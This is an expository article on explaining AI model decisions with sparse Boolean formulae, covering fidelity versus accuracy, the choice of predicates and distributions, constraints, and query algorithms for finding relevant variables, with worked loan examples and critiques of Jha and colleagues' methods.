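# Explaining AI decisions with sparse Boolean formulae

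## What it means to explain a model with a Boolean formula

A Boolean formula is a statement built from simpler true-or-false statements with the words AND, OR and NOT. Explainable AI is the field that tries to make the decisions of AI systems understandable to people, and its researchers use such formulae to describe what a complicated program, or model, does. The model may be a classifier that sorts loan applications, a planner that picks a route or a controller that steers a robot. Researchers want a short, readable formula that gives the same answer as the model on most or all inputs.

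Much of the demand for explanations is practical. In *Explaining AI Decisions Using Efficient Methods for Learning Sparse Boolean Formulae* (2018), Jha, Sahai and colleagues want systems that can answer their users' questions, that auditors can check, and that yield diagnostic information after a failure. In *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026), Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues cite legal pressure from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and AI Act, and add that a set of logical rules is easier to check for bias than a neural network.

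The idea predates its current name. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) described TREPAN, a program that generated inputs, used a trained neural network to classify them, and fitted a decision tree to the results. Jha and colleagues posed the problem for Boolean formulae in *On learning sparse Boolean formulae for explaining AI decisions*, presented at a NASA symposium in 2017, and extended the work in the 2018 journal article.

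### The parts of a formula

Suppose a lender's model receives twenty facts about each applicant, each true or false. Each fact is a predicate, and together they form the vocabulary, whose size n is 20. Only three predicates affect the outcome: a, "income is above the median"; b, "existing debt is below the median"; and c, "a guarantor has signed". The model approves the loan when (a AND b) OR c is true. An outsider does not know at the start that the other seventeen have no effect.

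A literal is a predicate or its negation, so a and NOT a are both literals. The two standard layouts for a formula are disjunctive normal form (DNF), which is an OR of ANDs of literals, and conjunctive normal form (CNF), which is an AND of ORs of literals. The loan rule is already in DNF, and in CNF it reads (a OR c) AND (b OR c). The textbook chapter *Our Adversary* (Jukna, 2012) shows that every true-or-false function has both forms, and that the DNF can be built with one AND for each input the function accepts. For the loan model, this gives 655,360 ANDs of twenty literals each. So some formula always fits a model whose output depends only on the vocabulary, but finding a short one is difficult.

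By Jukna's definition, a function depends on a variable if changing that variable changes the output for at least one setting of the other variables. The loan model depends on predicate a because an applicant with low debt and no guarantor gets the loan only with a high income. Predicate a makes no difference for applicants who have a guarantor, but one setting where it does is enough for dependence. The relevant variables of the loan model are a, b and c, and this set is called its support.

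### The question and the answer

Jha and colleagues assume only that the explainer can query the model, which means running it on any input and recording the output. They see little use in reading the model's internal workings. For example, a route planner's log may show that the planner never considered a certain square of the map, but not whether the square was unreachable or just hard to reach, which is what a user asking about that square wants to know.

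The paper opens with the example of a passenger in a driverless taxi who asks why the car did not take the Bay Bridge and expects an answer such as "there is too much traffic on the bridge". The formal version uses one vocabulary for questions and another for answers. The user's question is a formula about the output, φ_Q, such as "the route leaves out the bridge". The answer is a formula, φ_R, over predicates the user understands. It is a necessary and sufficient explanation if φ_R and φ_Q are true on exactly the same inputs (φ_R ⇔ φ_Q). It is a sufficient explanation if φ_Q is true whenever φ_R is (φ_R ⇒ φ_Q), which allows for other causes.

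The formula (a AND b) OR c is a necessary and sufficient answer to the question "why does the model approve?", while "a AND b" is only sufficient, because it misses everyone who gets the loan through a guarantor. The definition allows answers to mention outputs as well as inputs, so an answer could simply repeat the question. Jha and colleagues avoid this in their case studies by building answers from facts about the input, such as obstacles on a map.

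With a few hundred predicates, there are too many possible inputs to run the model on all of them. Jha and colleagues therefore add a weaker definition, in which the equivalence or the implication must hold only with probability at least κ when all settings of the predicates are equally likely. They stress that they use this uniform distribution only to make the estimate, and do not assume that the system's inputs will follow it in operation.

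The weak form of "sufficient" is easy to meet. An implication counts as true wherever its first half is false, so a formula that is rarely true passes almost automatically. For example, a formula that joins ten of the irrelevant loan predicates with AND is true on one input in 1,024, and it scores above 99.9% as a sufficient explanation of approval, and also of refusal. A more informative measure is the model's approval rate on the inputs where the formula is true. Here that rate is 62.5%, the same as over all inputs.

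Once the user has fixed a question, each query gives a yes-or-no answer to whether φ_Q holds for the output. Explaining the model then means learning an unknown formula from its values on chosen inputs. Jha and colleagues give algorithms that need few queries if the formula depends on only a few predicates.

### Two meanings of "sparse"

Jha and colleagues call a function k-sparse if its support has at most k members. Learning theorists call such a function a k-junta. The loan model is 3-sparse, and would still be 3-sparse if the vocabulary had a thousand predicates. One reason to want a small k is that people can handle only a limited number of interacting variables. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) cites research that puts the limit at four or five.

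But the user also has to read the formula, and its written size is different from its sparsity. The standard example is parity, which is true when an odd number of its variables are true. Parity of eight predicates is 8-sparse, but its DNF needs at least 128 ANDs and 1,024 literals. Jukna's short proof starts by supposing that one of the ANDs left out a variable. Changing that variable would leave the AND true but make an odd count even, so the formula would accept an input it should reject. Every AND must therefore contain a literal for each of the eight variables, which means it accepts exactly one input, and 128 inputs have an odd count. *Separating Circuits* (2021) records that a CNF needs at least as many clauses, each containing all eight variables.

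Dropping the fixed layout helps, up to a point. Rossman (2019) proves in *Gate elimination and formula lower bounds* that any formula for the parity of n variables in AND, OR and NOT has at least n² literals, and that n² is enough when n is a power of two. The shortest such formula for the parity of eight predicates therefore has 64 literals. An OR of 64 different predicates is just as long and has eight times as many relevant variables, yet most people would find it far easier to follow.

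A formula's size also depends on which connectives it may use. "At least three of these five" is one short expression if the language has a counting operator. *BoolXLLM* (2026), which describes a rule-learning system with such operators, reports that the same statement in CNF takes 13 clauses and 29 literals, and uses 11 variables instead of five. Craven and Shavlik also allowed counting tests in their trees, and counted one symbol for each condition a test listed.

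Even for a single formula the count can vary. Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues (2023), in *Short Boolean Formulas as Explanations in Practice*, count every predicate, NOT, AND and OR as one symbol. On a German data set of loan decisions they found this formula of size 6:

NOT (negative account balance AND loan duration above the median) OR employment at managerial level

The formula has three relevant variables. Moving the NOT inwards, so that it applies to the two predicates separately, gives an equivalent formula with three literals and seven symbols. A formula's size needs to be reported with the rule used to count it.

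### Fidelity and accuracy

The German formula is wrong about 27% of the applicants in the data, so its accuracy, the share of inputs on which it agrees with the true label, is 73%. This calculation involves no other model. Jaakkola and colleagues point out that the target could also be the decisions of a black-box classifier. The same calculation would then give the formula's fidelity, the share of inputs on which it agrees with the classifier. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) likewise measures fidelity with ordinary accuracy scores, using the black box's outputs in place of the true labels.

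Fidelity and accuracy can differ a good deal. On a heart-disease data set, Craven and Shavlik's extracted tree agreed with the neural network on 94.1% of test cases and with the correct diagnosis on 81.8%. The network itself was right on 84.5%. On a data set of DNA sequences, the tree's accuracy (87.6%) was higher than its fidelity (85.7%). This can happen because a case where the tree is right and the network is wrong counts toward accuracy but against fidelity. With two classes, one of them is right whenever they disagree, and the published averages imply that on the DNA data it was the tree about two times in five.

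The formula and the model cannot differ in accuracy by more than the share of inputs on which they disagree, so 97% fidelity keeps their accuracies within three percentage points of each other. High fidelity gives no such guarantee for models that predict a quantity. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear model to the network's predictions. The linear model's R², the share of variation it accounts for, was 0.92 against the network's predictions but 0.67 against the real costs. A linear model fitted directly to the costs scored 0.78.

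An explanation should reproduce the model's mistakes, because they are part of what the user is asking about. If the guarantor rule in the loan model is an error, (a AND b) OR c exposes it by matching the model with perfect fidelity. The formula a AND b might well predict repayment better, but it would hide the error. Burger (2026) concludes in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* that fidelity and real-world accuracy need separate assessments.

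### The whole model or one decision

So far the formula has described the model over all inputs, which makes it a global explanation. A local explanation covers one decision. Fossemò and colleagues treat both as cases of one definition. An explanation on a region of the input space is a description whose complexity stays below a set limit and whose error on that region is close to the lowest that any candidate description achieves. The explanation is global if the region contains all the inputs on which the model is supposed to work, and local if it contains only inputs within some distance of a particular one. Because a description's error is compared only with that of other candidates, a poor description can qualify when all of them are poor, so its fidelity still has to be reported as a number.

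In the loan example, the single literal c is a local explanation for an applicant with a guarantor. It is a sufficient condition, meaning a set of literals that are true of this applicant and fix the output whatever the values of the other predicates. For an applicant with low income and no guarantor, NOT a and NOT c are together sufficient for refusal.

Good local explanations do not by themselves provide a global one. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced the local method LIME, observes that features that matter across the whole model may be unimportant near a given input, and vice versa. For example, income is decisive for many applicants without a guarantor but makes no difference for those who have one.

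Koriche and Bounia use a softer local measure called relevance. They fix some of the applicant's predicates, draw the rest at random, and record how often the model's decision stays the same. Averaging this over applicants gives a global version. Unlike fidelity, relevance scores a set of predicates without specifying how they combine.

### Fidelity under a named distribution

A formula's fidelity depends on how often each input occurs. In the loan example, the shorter formula "a AND b" disagrees with the model only about applicants who have a guarantor (c) and fail at least one of the other two conditions. If all inputs are equally likely, these are 1/2 × 3/4, or 37.5%, of applicants, so the fidelity is 62.5%. If instead c is true for only 4% of applicants, while a and b each hold for half and all three are independent, the disagreement falls to 0.04 × 3/4, or 3%, and the same formula has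 a fidelity of 97% to the same model.

| Explanation | Fidelity, all inputs equally likely | Fidelity, c true for 4% |
|---|---|---|
| (a AND b) OR c | 100% | 100% |
| a AND b | 62.5% | 97% |
| c | 87.5% | 76% |
| approve everyone | 62.5% | 28% |
| refuse everyone | 37.5% | 72% |

Changing the distribution changes the formulas' ranking as well as their scores. Under the uniform distribution, the best short formula is "c", and "a AND b" does no better than predicting that the model approves everyone. Among real applicants, "a AND b" clearly scores highest. A fidelity score is therefore meaningless unless its author names the distribution, and a method that samples all inputs uniformly can choose a formula that poorly explains the model's decisions about actual applicants.

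The last two rows are included because a high score can also be easy to get. Burger proposes dividing an explanation's disagreement by that of a simple reference predictor and subtracting the result from one. "a AND b" scores 0 in the first column and about 0.89 in the second when the reference is the better of the two constant answers.

Measurements on trained models show the same dependence, and a stand-in's average fit over a wide region can hide a bad fit near the input being explained. Eshbaugh fitted a linear stand-in to a network that predicts Californian house prices. Its R² against the network was about 0.65 in the middle of the income range and 0.29 in the poorest tenth. Burger tested local stand-ins for a small neural network. The mean squared gap between the network's predicted probability and the stand-in's was 0.054 over the whole sampled neighbourhood and 0.109 close to the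 input that the stand-in was meant to explain.

Some distributions include impossible inputs. Burger generated artificial records by adding random noise to real ones from a census data set, and about 73% of the artificial records broke a physical constraint, for example by having negative capital gains. Preserving the correlations between features did not change that share. The same problem can arise with predicates. If the vocabulary includes "under 25" and "over 60", a uniform distribution over it makes both true for a quarter of all applicants.

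Local explanations also depend on the distribution. For example, "NOT a" (low income) could be offered as the reason the model rejects an applicant with low income, low debt and no guarantor. The model rejects half of all low-income applicants if every input is equally likely, but 96% of them if 4% of applicants have a guarantor.

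## Choosing the true-or-false statements a formula can use

Before the search for a formula starts, someone has to turn the model's raw inputs into true-or-false statements, called predicates. The formula can use only these predicates, so the choice of predicates limits how faithful and how readable the formula can be.

### From raw inputs to predicates

Jha and colleagues take predicates from the user or the developer, or extract them from the conditions in the program's code. *Medical Heuristic Learning* (2026), a paper on clinical decision rules, formally defines the standard recipe for data in tables. A predicate on a number compares it with a constant, as in "age ≥ 60". A predicate on a category checks whether the value belongs to a chosen set, as in "blood group is A or AB". The simplest choice is one predicate per category, so a feature with four categories becomes four predicates.

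Some inputs are harder to turn into true-or-false statements, or predicates. In their case studies, Jha and colleagues describe a route planner's map with predicates of the form "this cell contains an obstacle". For a team of robots, the predicates describe events, such as "the top door is closed at time step 4". For 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, each predicate covers a 4-by-4 block of pixels, which the explainer sets entirely dark or entirely clear.

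For text, a predicate can be a small program. *UNMASK* (2026) studies classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its predicates include "the second sentence contains a negation word" and "more than half of the words overlap". Of the sentence pairs for which the negation predicate is true, 53% are labelled "contradiction". In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (2026), language models write yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text explicitly criticises a product, and answer them for each text. Predicates like these let a formula use human concepts, but the formula then describes each text as the program or model labelled it, including any mistakes. Researchers also read predicates from a neural network's internal activations.

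### One cut or many

The choice of cut points matters a great deal for numeric features. Suppose a lender's model approves applicants for a subsidised loan when their income lies between the 20th and 80th percentiles. The model approves 60% of applicants on each side of the median, so a single cut there is useless, and the best available formula, "approve everyone", has a fidelity of 60%. With a cut at every tenth percentile, the formula "income is above the 20th percentile AND NOT above the 80th" matches the model exactly.

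| Cuts on income | Predicates | Income ranges | Different rules a formula can express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median only | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Every tenth percentile | 9 | 10 | 1,024 |
| Between all of 1,000 distinct incomes | 999 | 1,000 | about 10³⁰¹ |

A table with twenty numerical features would need 20, 180 or 19,980 predicates if each feature needed 1, 9 or 999. Categorical features add more. Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues (2024) split each numerical feature at its median in *Interpretable classifiers for tabular data via feature selection and discretization*, but the 32 features of a road-safety data set still became 324 predicates.

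Coarse cuts make different inputs look the same. If two applicants agree on every predicate but get different outputs, no formula can be right about both. The most accurate formula gives each group of matching applicants the group's most common output. Jaakkola and colleagues (2023) call the remaining error the ideal error. They expected median cuts to reduce accuracy on a set of radar readings, where their formula had an error of 14%, compared with 4% for a neural network that used the original numbers.

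The loss of accuracy can be larger. With median cuts, the 2024 formulas of Jaakkola and colleagues correctly classified 74.7% of the Covertype data set and 72.1% of the Electricity data set. The best methods that combine many decision trees reached 97.8% and 93.3%. Part of the gap may instead come from a limit of ten predicates per formula, though there were only 14 predicates to choose from for Electricity.

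### Choosing the cuts during the search

*Globally Interpretable Classifiers via Boolean Formulas with Dynamic Propositions* (Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues, 2024), from the same group, uses a logic solver to choose the cut for each numeric feature while it searches for the most accurate formula of a given length. A second version chooses an interval with a lower and an upper limit. The interval version could express the subsidised-loan rule, but the single-cut version could not, because it allows only one cut per feature in any formula.

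Across seven data sets, the formulas averaged 5.6 symbols with median cuts, 4.4 with chosen cuts and 3.6 with intervals. The comparison slightly favors intervals, because an interval counts as one symbol although it contains two numbers. The slower searches could also run out of time before reaching longer formulas.

Letting the solver choose the cut, rather than fixing it at the median, clearly improved accuracy on only one data set, which concerns students who drop out. For the number of course units a student passed in the second semester, the solver chose a cut of 2, while the median is 5. On several of the other data sets the median did as well or slightly better, because a solver that chooses the cuts can also fit them to noise in the training data.

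Giving the search more freedom to choose cuts can make it much slower. On a diabetes data set, the average search took 19 seconds with median cuts, 17 hours with chosen single cuts and 53 hours with intervals, all on a computing cluster. The order sometimes reverses. On bank-marketing data, the search took 69 hours with median cuts and 27 with chosen single cuts, possibly because the latter search stopped at shorter formulas.

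*BoolXLLM* gets its cuts from a language model, GPT-5.2. The model receives the names, descriptions and units of the features, along with what the formula should predict. It returns a list of features to keep, with cuts for the numeric ones. This is meant to replace cuts such as "age > 36.33" with ones that mean something to people, such as "age > 35".

The published test covers one data set, with 20 features from a bank's telephone campaign. The language model dropped four features, and the resulting formula had a balanced accuracy of 86% (the average of its accuracies on the two classes). The paper calls this comparable to the result with all 20 features but does not give that figure. For the length of the call, the language model proposed a cutoff of 400 seconds instead of the standard method's 393. The paper reports that this did not reduce predictive power, again without figures. The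 paper does not test whether people understand the new formulas better. The data set has been public since 2012, so the language model may have been trained on it.

When a formula explains another model, rounding its thresholds can make it less faithful to that model. If the model switches at 393 seconds, a formula that uses 400 can be wrong about every call in between. The loss of fidelity is at most the share of calls that fall in that gap, which is easy to measure and worth reporting.

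### When a needed predicate is missing

Jha and colleagues describe two possible outcomes when the vocabulary lacks a predicate that the explanation needs. The explainer may find inputs that match on every predicate in the vocabulary but get different outputs, which shows that no formula fits and a predicate is missing. Alternatively, a single formula may fit all the answers and still be wrong, which they consider very unlikely in practice. They recommend including every potentially useful predicate, because the number of queries their method needs grows only with the logarithm of the vocabulary's size.

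When the vocabulary leaves out a statement the model uses, the explainer can return the wrong formula most of the time. Suppose the vocabulary for the earlier loan model, (a AND b) OR c, leaves out c, the guarantor, and 4% of applicants have one. The explainer tests one randomly chosen applicant for each of the four combinations of a and b. The applicant with a high income and low debt always gets the loan. The other three get it only if they have a guarantor, so the model refuses all three with probability 0.96³, or 88%. The explainer then reports "a AND b", and the test results give no sign that a statement is missing.

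The final step of the method, as Jha and colleagues describe it, can never reveal the gap. Once the relevant variables are known, the method takes two formulas over them that fit all the answers so far and queries an input on which the two disagree. Both formulas agree on every combination of values already tried, so each query tries a new one. Each combination therefore gets only one answer, and some formula always fits the results.

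Repeating queries solves this, but in the loan example the explainer would need about 25 applicants for each of the three combinations to have a 95% chance of finding a contradiction. The facts outside the vocabulary must also vary between queries. If the explainer copies one applicant without a guarantor and edits only income and debt, it will never find a contradiction. But varying these facts can cause errors in the search for relevant variables, because a guarantor's effect may look like the effect of whatever predicate the explainer changed at the same time.

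A larger vocabulary helps only if someone thinks of the missing predicate. Rare circumstances are easy to overlook and are the hardest to detect by repeating queries.

Adding predicates also makes it more likely that some will match the decisions by coincidence. With ten recorded decisions and irrelevant predicates that behave like coin flips, the chance that at least one predicate or its negation matches all ten decisions is 4% for 20 predicates and 86% for 1,000. An explainer who can query the model can remove these coincidences with few queries, since each one eliminates about half of those remaining. The advice to include everything is therefore reasonable for someone who can query the model, but risky for someone who has only a fixed set of records.

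The 2023 study by Jaakkola and colleagues shows that, with k predicates and n records, the best formula's error on the records is on average at most ½√(2ᵏ/n) below the lowest error possible with those predicates. With three predicates and 1,000 records, this limit is 4.5 percentage points. Ten predicates would need 128,000 records for the same limit. The result assumes that the k predicates are fixed in advance. If they are instead the best three out of hundreds, chance can widen the gap.

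### Predicates that depend on each other

Large vocabularies also contain many predicates that constrain one another. Nine income thresholds give 512 combinations of true and false, but only ten describe a possible income. The rest are contradictory, such as "above the 80th percentile but not above the 20th". With one predicate per job category, exactly one must be true, and switching only that one to false leaves the applicant with no job category.

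The digit images probably have the same problem. Jha and colleagues list 576 block predicates, but only 49 separate 4-by-4 blocks fit in the image, so the blocks presumably overlap. If two blocks overlap, one cannot be entirely dark while the other is entirely clear.

The definition of a relevant variable involves changing one predicate while the others stay fixed. Sometimes no input matches the resulting combination of predicate values, so the explainer cannot run the query. In other cases the model can process the input, but the input describes a case that does not exist. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) gives the example of retired children, which appear when an explainer shuffles each feature's values in a data set independently.

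Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, argue that shuffling features forces a model to extrapolate to regions with little or no data. A model's output there is largely an accident of training. They found that shuffling exaggerates the importance of correlated features. This did not happen when they shuffled the inputs of the true function behind the data, so the exaggeration came from the trained model's extrapolation.

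Some researchers reply that these queries are "true to the model", since the model does give an output for them. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) accepts that they can help with debugging and robustness checks, but points out that models trained on the same data, with similar test results, disagree in these regions. It also argues that most users want to know how a model behaves where it is at least supposed to be competent. Whether to use these queries depends on the question. A tester who wants to know whether a false application could fool the model should try the retired child, while an applicant who asks why the model refused a loan needs an answer about applicants who could exist.

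### Adding known constraints

An explainer who knows which inputs are possible can add this knowledge to the search as constraints. A set of literals then only has to guarantee the same output for every possible input that satisfies it to count as a sufficient condition.

Including known constraints between features can shorten explanations. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) describes a classifier that offers students interviews based on the courses they took. For one student, the only sufficient condition is that the student took courses P and A but not L. Once the search includes the rule that P is a prerequisite for A, the literal for P is redundant, because any student who took A also took P.

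In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) extracted such rules automatically from data, for example "a husband is married". For a neural network trained on census data, using the rules reduced the average size of the smallest sufficient condition from 7.5 features to 3.0. Answers to "why not?" questions, which give the smallest set of features that must change to alter the decision, grew from an average of 1.4 features to 2.2. In one example, changing a man's marital status to "married" reverses the prediction, but he is also recorded as not in a family, so a realistic change has to alter both features.

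Constraints can remove variables from the support. Yu and colleagues give the example of a model that computes the parity of a, b and c when a and b are always equal. Changing a alone would reverse the output, but a and b can only change together, which leaves the output the same. The model therefore depends only on c for inputs that can occur.

The extra time was small in their tests. Finding a sufficient condition for one of the neural networks' decisions took 152 milliseconds on average with the rules and 196 without them. Answering a "why not?" question took 199 milliseconds with the rules and 179 without them. Extracting the rules took less than 30 seconds for 59 of the 62 data sets.

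The rules are a weaker point. On average they held for more than 99% of unseen records, but each data set had about 2,000 rules, so a real person could easily be an exception to one. An explanation that relies on that rule may be false for that person. Yu and colleagues therefore list the rules each explanation uses, so that a reader can reject a bad rule.

Constraints can also produce reasons based on features the model does not use. Suppose a model refuses everyone without a university degree and uses no other information. If everyone with a degree has finished school, then "did not finish school" is a sufficient condition for refusal, even though the model does not use schooling. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, show that the number of such reasons can grow very large. In their example, with 20 features, the model uses only one, which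 is true exactly when at least 10 of the other 19 are true. One decision can then have 92,378 superfluous reasons besides the real one.

Their remedy is to keep only the sufficient conditions that cover the most possible inputs. "No degree" covers everyone who did not finish school and others too, so it replaces the superfluous reason. This makes the conditions harder to check. Checking an ordinary sufficient condition requires ruling out a counterexample among all inputs, which is already a hard problem (co-NP-complete). The new check must also find a counterexample to every rival condition with wider coverage, which puts it in a class that computer scientists believe is harder still (Π₂ᴾ-complete).

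Cooper and Amgoud also offer a version that checks conditions only against a sample of inputs. It runs in polynomial time and works on black-box models, but its explanations can contradict each other. For example, if the sample contains mice and eagles but no platypus, the method accepts "it milks its young" as sufficient for being a mammal and "it lays eggs" as sufficient for not being one, even though a platypus does both.

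When nobody can write down the constraints, an explainer can train a second model to generate realistic inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends this approach but notes that someone has to verify the second model too.

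## Finding the few relevant variables by querying the model

After the user chooses a vocabulary, Jha and colleagues build an explanation in two steps. They first find its support, the predicates that affect the output, and then work out how those predicates combine. A large vocabulary could make the first step impossible, since 576 predicates have about 10¹⁷³ different settings. Their two algorithms for finding the support both search for two inputs that differ in a single predicate and produce different outputs.

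### Binary search between two inputs

The first algorithm runs the model on random inputs until two of them get different outputs. Suppose these two differ on 64 predicates. At least one of the 64 must be relevant, because the two inputs are otherwise the same. The algorithm builds a third input that copies the first on half of the 64 predicates and the second on the other half. The third input's output differs from that of one of the first two. The algorithm keeps the third input and the one whose output differs from it, and these differ on only 32 predicates. After six halvings, the pair differs on one predicate, which must be relevant.

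The algorithm records this predicate and then runs two more searches, one with it fixed to true and one with it fixed to false. Both searches are necessary because another predicate may matter in only one case. In the loan model (a AND b) OR c, for example, low debt (b) makes no difference to applicants with a low income. A branch of the search ends when the model gives the same output for a whole batch of random inputs.

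Jha and colleagues trace the algorithm on the formula x1 OR x2, with a vocabulary of five predicates:

| Step | New input, x1 to x5 | Output | The pair now differs on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | T F T F F and F F F T T | true and false | x1, x3, x4, x5 |
| Halve | T F T T T | true | x1, x3 |
| Halve | T F F T T | true | x1 |
| Random pair with x1 false | F T T T T and F F T F F | true and false | x2, x4, x5 |
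| Halve | F T T F F | true | x2 |

With x1 fixed to true, the output is always true, so that branch ends. The two branches that also fix x2 end in the same way, and the algorithm reports x1 and x2.

If a user wants only a sufficient explanation, the search can follow one branch each time instead of both. It then makes at most k + 1 calls, where k is the number of relevant predicates.

### How many random inputs are enough

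The algorithm has to decide when a run of identical outputs is long enough to end a branch. Suppose the output still depends on some of the k relevant predicates. These have at most 2ᵏ settings, and at least one setting gives a different output from the input that the algorithm already has. A random input has that setting with probability at least 1/2ᵏ. The chance that m random inputs all miss it is at most (1 − 1/2ᵏ)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−m/2ᵏ). To keep this chance below 1 − κ, where κ is the confidence the user wants, it is enough to take

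m = 2ᵏ ln(1/(1 − κ))

For k = 5 and κ = 0.9, this is 32 × 2.303, which rounds up to 74 queries. A confidence of 99% requires 148. Each additional relevant predicate doubles the number, but the size of the vocabulary does not affect it.

The calculation shows that if the output is not constant, the samples will include different outputs with probability at least κ. Jha and colleagues instead describe κ as the probability that the output is constant when all the samples give the same result. The probability that the output is constant after 74 identical results also depends on how likely it was to be constant before sampling.

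The formula also requires k, the number of relevant predicates, which the user of a black-box model does not know. If the user assumes five and the model accepts only inputs on which ten particular predicates are all true, there is a 93% chance that 74 random inputs will all be refused and the search will end without finding anything. Having a known input for each output avoids this problem at the start. A lender's files, for example, contain both approved and refused applicants, so the algorithm can start halving between one of each without random sampling.

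The user can also test the assumption that the model is k-sparse. According to *Junta correlation is testable* (2019), k/ε queries, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to distinguish a k-sparse function from one that differs from every k-sparse function on at least a fraction ε of inputs. The number of queries does not depend on the size of the vocabulary. But a model that passes the test can still depend on additional predicates for a fraction of inputs smaller than ε.

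### The cost and confidence of the whole search

In the worst case, every branch keeps finding new relevant predicates until it has fixed all k. The search then makes 2ᵏ − 1 calls that find a predicate and 2ᵏ calls that find nothing, which is 63 calls for k = 5. With 576 predicates and κ = 0.9, each call uses at most 74 random inputs and each of the 31 halving searches takes at most ten queries, for a total of just under 5,000 queries. Jha and colleagues show that the total grows in proportion to 2²ᵏ ln(n/(1 − κ)), where n is the size of the vocabulary. Doubling the vocabulary adds one query to each halving search, or 31 in this example.

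The 90% confidence applies to a single call, however, and errors can accumulate. A call can go wrong only if the output still varies, but there may be 31 such calls. If each independently had a 10% chance of failing, all 31 would succeed only 4% of the time.

The real loss is much smaller. Once the algorithm has fixed one relevant predicate, at most four remain, so at least one random input in 16 reveals any remaining variation. The 74 samples then miss it at most 1% of the time. After two fixed predicates, they miss it at most 0.01% of the time. Adding the chances of a miss for the first call, the two calls below it and the four below those gives about 12%, so the guarantee for the whole search is about 88% rather than the 90% that Jha and colleagues state.

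A simple fix uses the union bound, the rule that the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the individual failure probabilities. If each call fails with probability at most (1 − κ)/2ᵏ, the whole search fails with probability at most 1 − κ. Each call then needs 2ᵏ ln(2ᵏ/(1 − κ)) samples, which is 185 for k = 5 and κ = 0.9.

The repair need not increase the number of random inputs the search uses. Each time the algorithm fixes a relevant predicate, fewer remain, so it can halve the number of inputs at each level, and it needs none once it has fixed all five. The whole search then takes about 940 random inputs instead of 63 × 74, or 4,662, and has the full 90% guarantee.

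### Proving relevance and inferring irrelevance

Two inputs that differ only in one predicate but get different outputs prove that the predicate is relevant, and anyone can check this by running the model twice. If the model is deterministic and nothing outside the vocabulary changes between the two runs, the algorithm never reports an irrelevant predicate as relevant, though it may miss a relevant one.

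A single pair of inputs can prove that a predicate is relevant, but no pair can prove that it is irrelevant, because the predicate might matter on an untested input. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a lender's model uses an applicant's nationality. If two applications differ only in nationality and get different decisions, the model uses it. If the auditor tries 300 random pairs and the two decisions match in every pair, the model may still use nationality in rare cases.

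The auditor can limit how often this happens. *Quantum Algorithms for Learning and Testing Juntas* (Atici and Servedio, 2007) defines a variable's influence as the probability that changing it changes the output, for a uniformly random input. If nationality had an influence of 1% or more, 300 random pairs would reveal it at least 95% of the time. In the loan model (a AND b) OR c, the guarantor has an influence of 75%, while income and debt each have 25%. The support includes all three without ranking them, and it would also include a predicate that changed one decision in a million.

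A user who knows k can be certain which predicates are irrelevant, but this takes more queries. Bshouty and Costa (2017) explain in *Exact Learning of Juntas from Membership Queries* that the queries must include every combination of true and false for every set of k predicates. Suppose one combination is missing and the model has refused every input so far. The model might refuse everything, or it might accept exactly the inputs with the missing combination, and the results would be the same in both cases.

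Covering every combination takes at least on the order of 2ᵏ log n inputs. By Bshouty and Costa's calculation, about 1,050 random inputs have a 90% chance of covering every combination of values for every set of five predicates out of 576, whereas 74 inputs give 90% confidence about a single function. Without a limit on k, certainty would require testing every possible input.

### The random walk

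The second algorithm changes at most one predicate at a time. It starts from a random input, and at each step it picks one of the n predicates at random and flips it with probability 1/2. If the output changes, the predicate it has just flipped is relevant. If the output stays the same for a set number of steps, the algorithm stops. Since the user does not know k, the algorithm tries k = 1, then k = 2 and so on, with a higher limit each time. For k relevant predicates, the limit is

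2ᵏ × 2k²(1 + ln k) × ln(n/(1 − κ))

Jha and colleagues add up the limits and conclude that the walk needs at most 2ᵏ⁺¹ × 2k²(1 + ln k) × ln(n/(1 − κ)) queries. This bound is smaller than the one for binary search by a factor of 2ᵏ divided by a polynomial in k when k is large, but it is larger when k is small. With five relevant predicates out of 576 and κ = 0.9, the formula gives about 72,000 queries, compared with fewer than 5,000 for binary search.

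The limit is also too low for large vocabularies. If a model depends on only one of 576 predicates, each step flips that predicate with probability 1/1,152. The limit for k = 1 and κ = 0.9 is 35 steps, so the walk finds the predicate only 3% of the time. Otherwise, it stops and reports that no predicate is relevant.

The mistake is in the estimate of the walk's mixing time, the number of steps before its position is close to a uniformly random input. Jha and colleagues give a bound of less than k(1 + ln k) steps. Their proof assumes that each step chooses among the k relevant predicates, but the walk chooses among all n. *MCMC Learning* (Kanade and Mossel, 2013) describes the same walk and gives a mixing time of order n log n.

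The number of steps must therefore grow at least in proportion to the size of the vocabulary, and only binary search has the logarithmic growth that Jha and colleagues claim for both algorithms. They report only 37 to 65 runs for the walk in their planner tests with 177 predicates, so the program they used may have differed from the published description.

### Earlier work on juntas

The problem of finding a few relevant variables among many is much older than explainable AI. *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (Bshouty, 2017) traces it to a 1943 paper by Robert Dorfman about testing American army recruits for syphilis. Testing each recruit separately was expensive, so Dorfman proposed mixing blood samples and testing the mixture. A mixture is positive if at least one donor is infected, so the result is an OR over the infected recruits. Finding those recruits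 means finding the variables that an unknown OR depends on.

*Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields* (2025) credits Avrim Blum and Pat Langley with posing the general problem, for any k-junta, in 1994. "K-junta" is the learning theorists' name for a k-sparse function. The halving search was also well known before Jha and colleagues used it. Bshouty and Costa call it folklore and cite a 2003 note by Blum. Jha and colleagues call their method for finding relevant variables novel and cite none of the papers on juntas.

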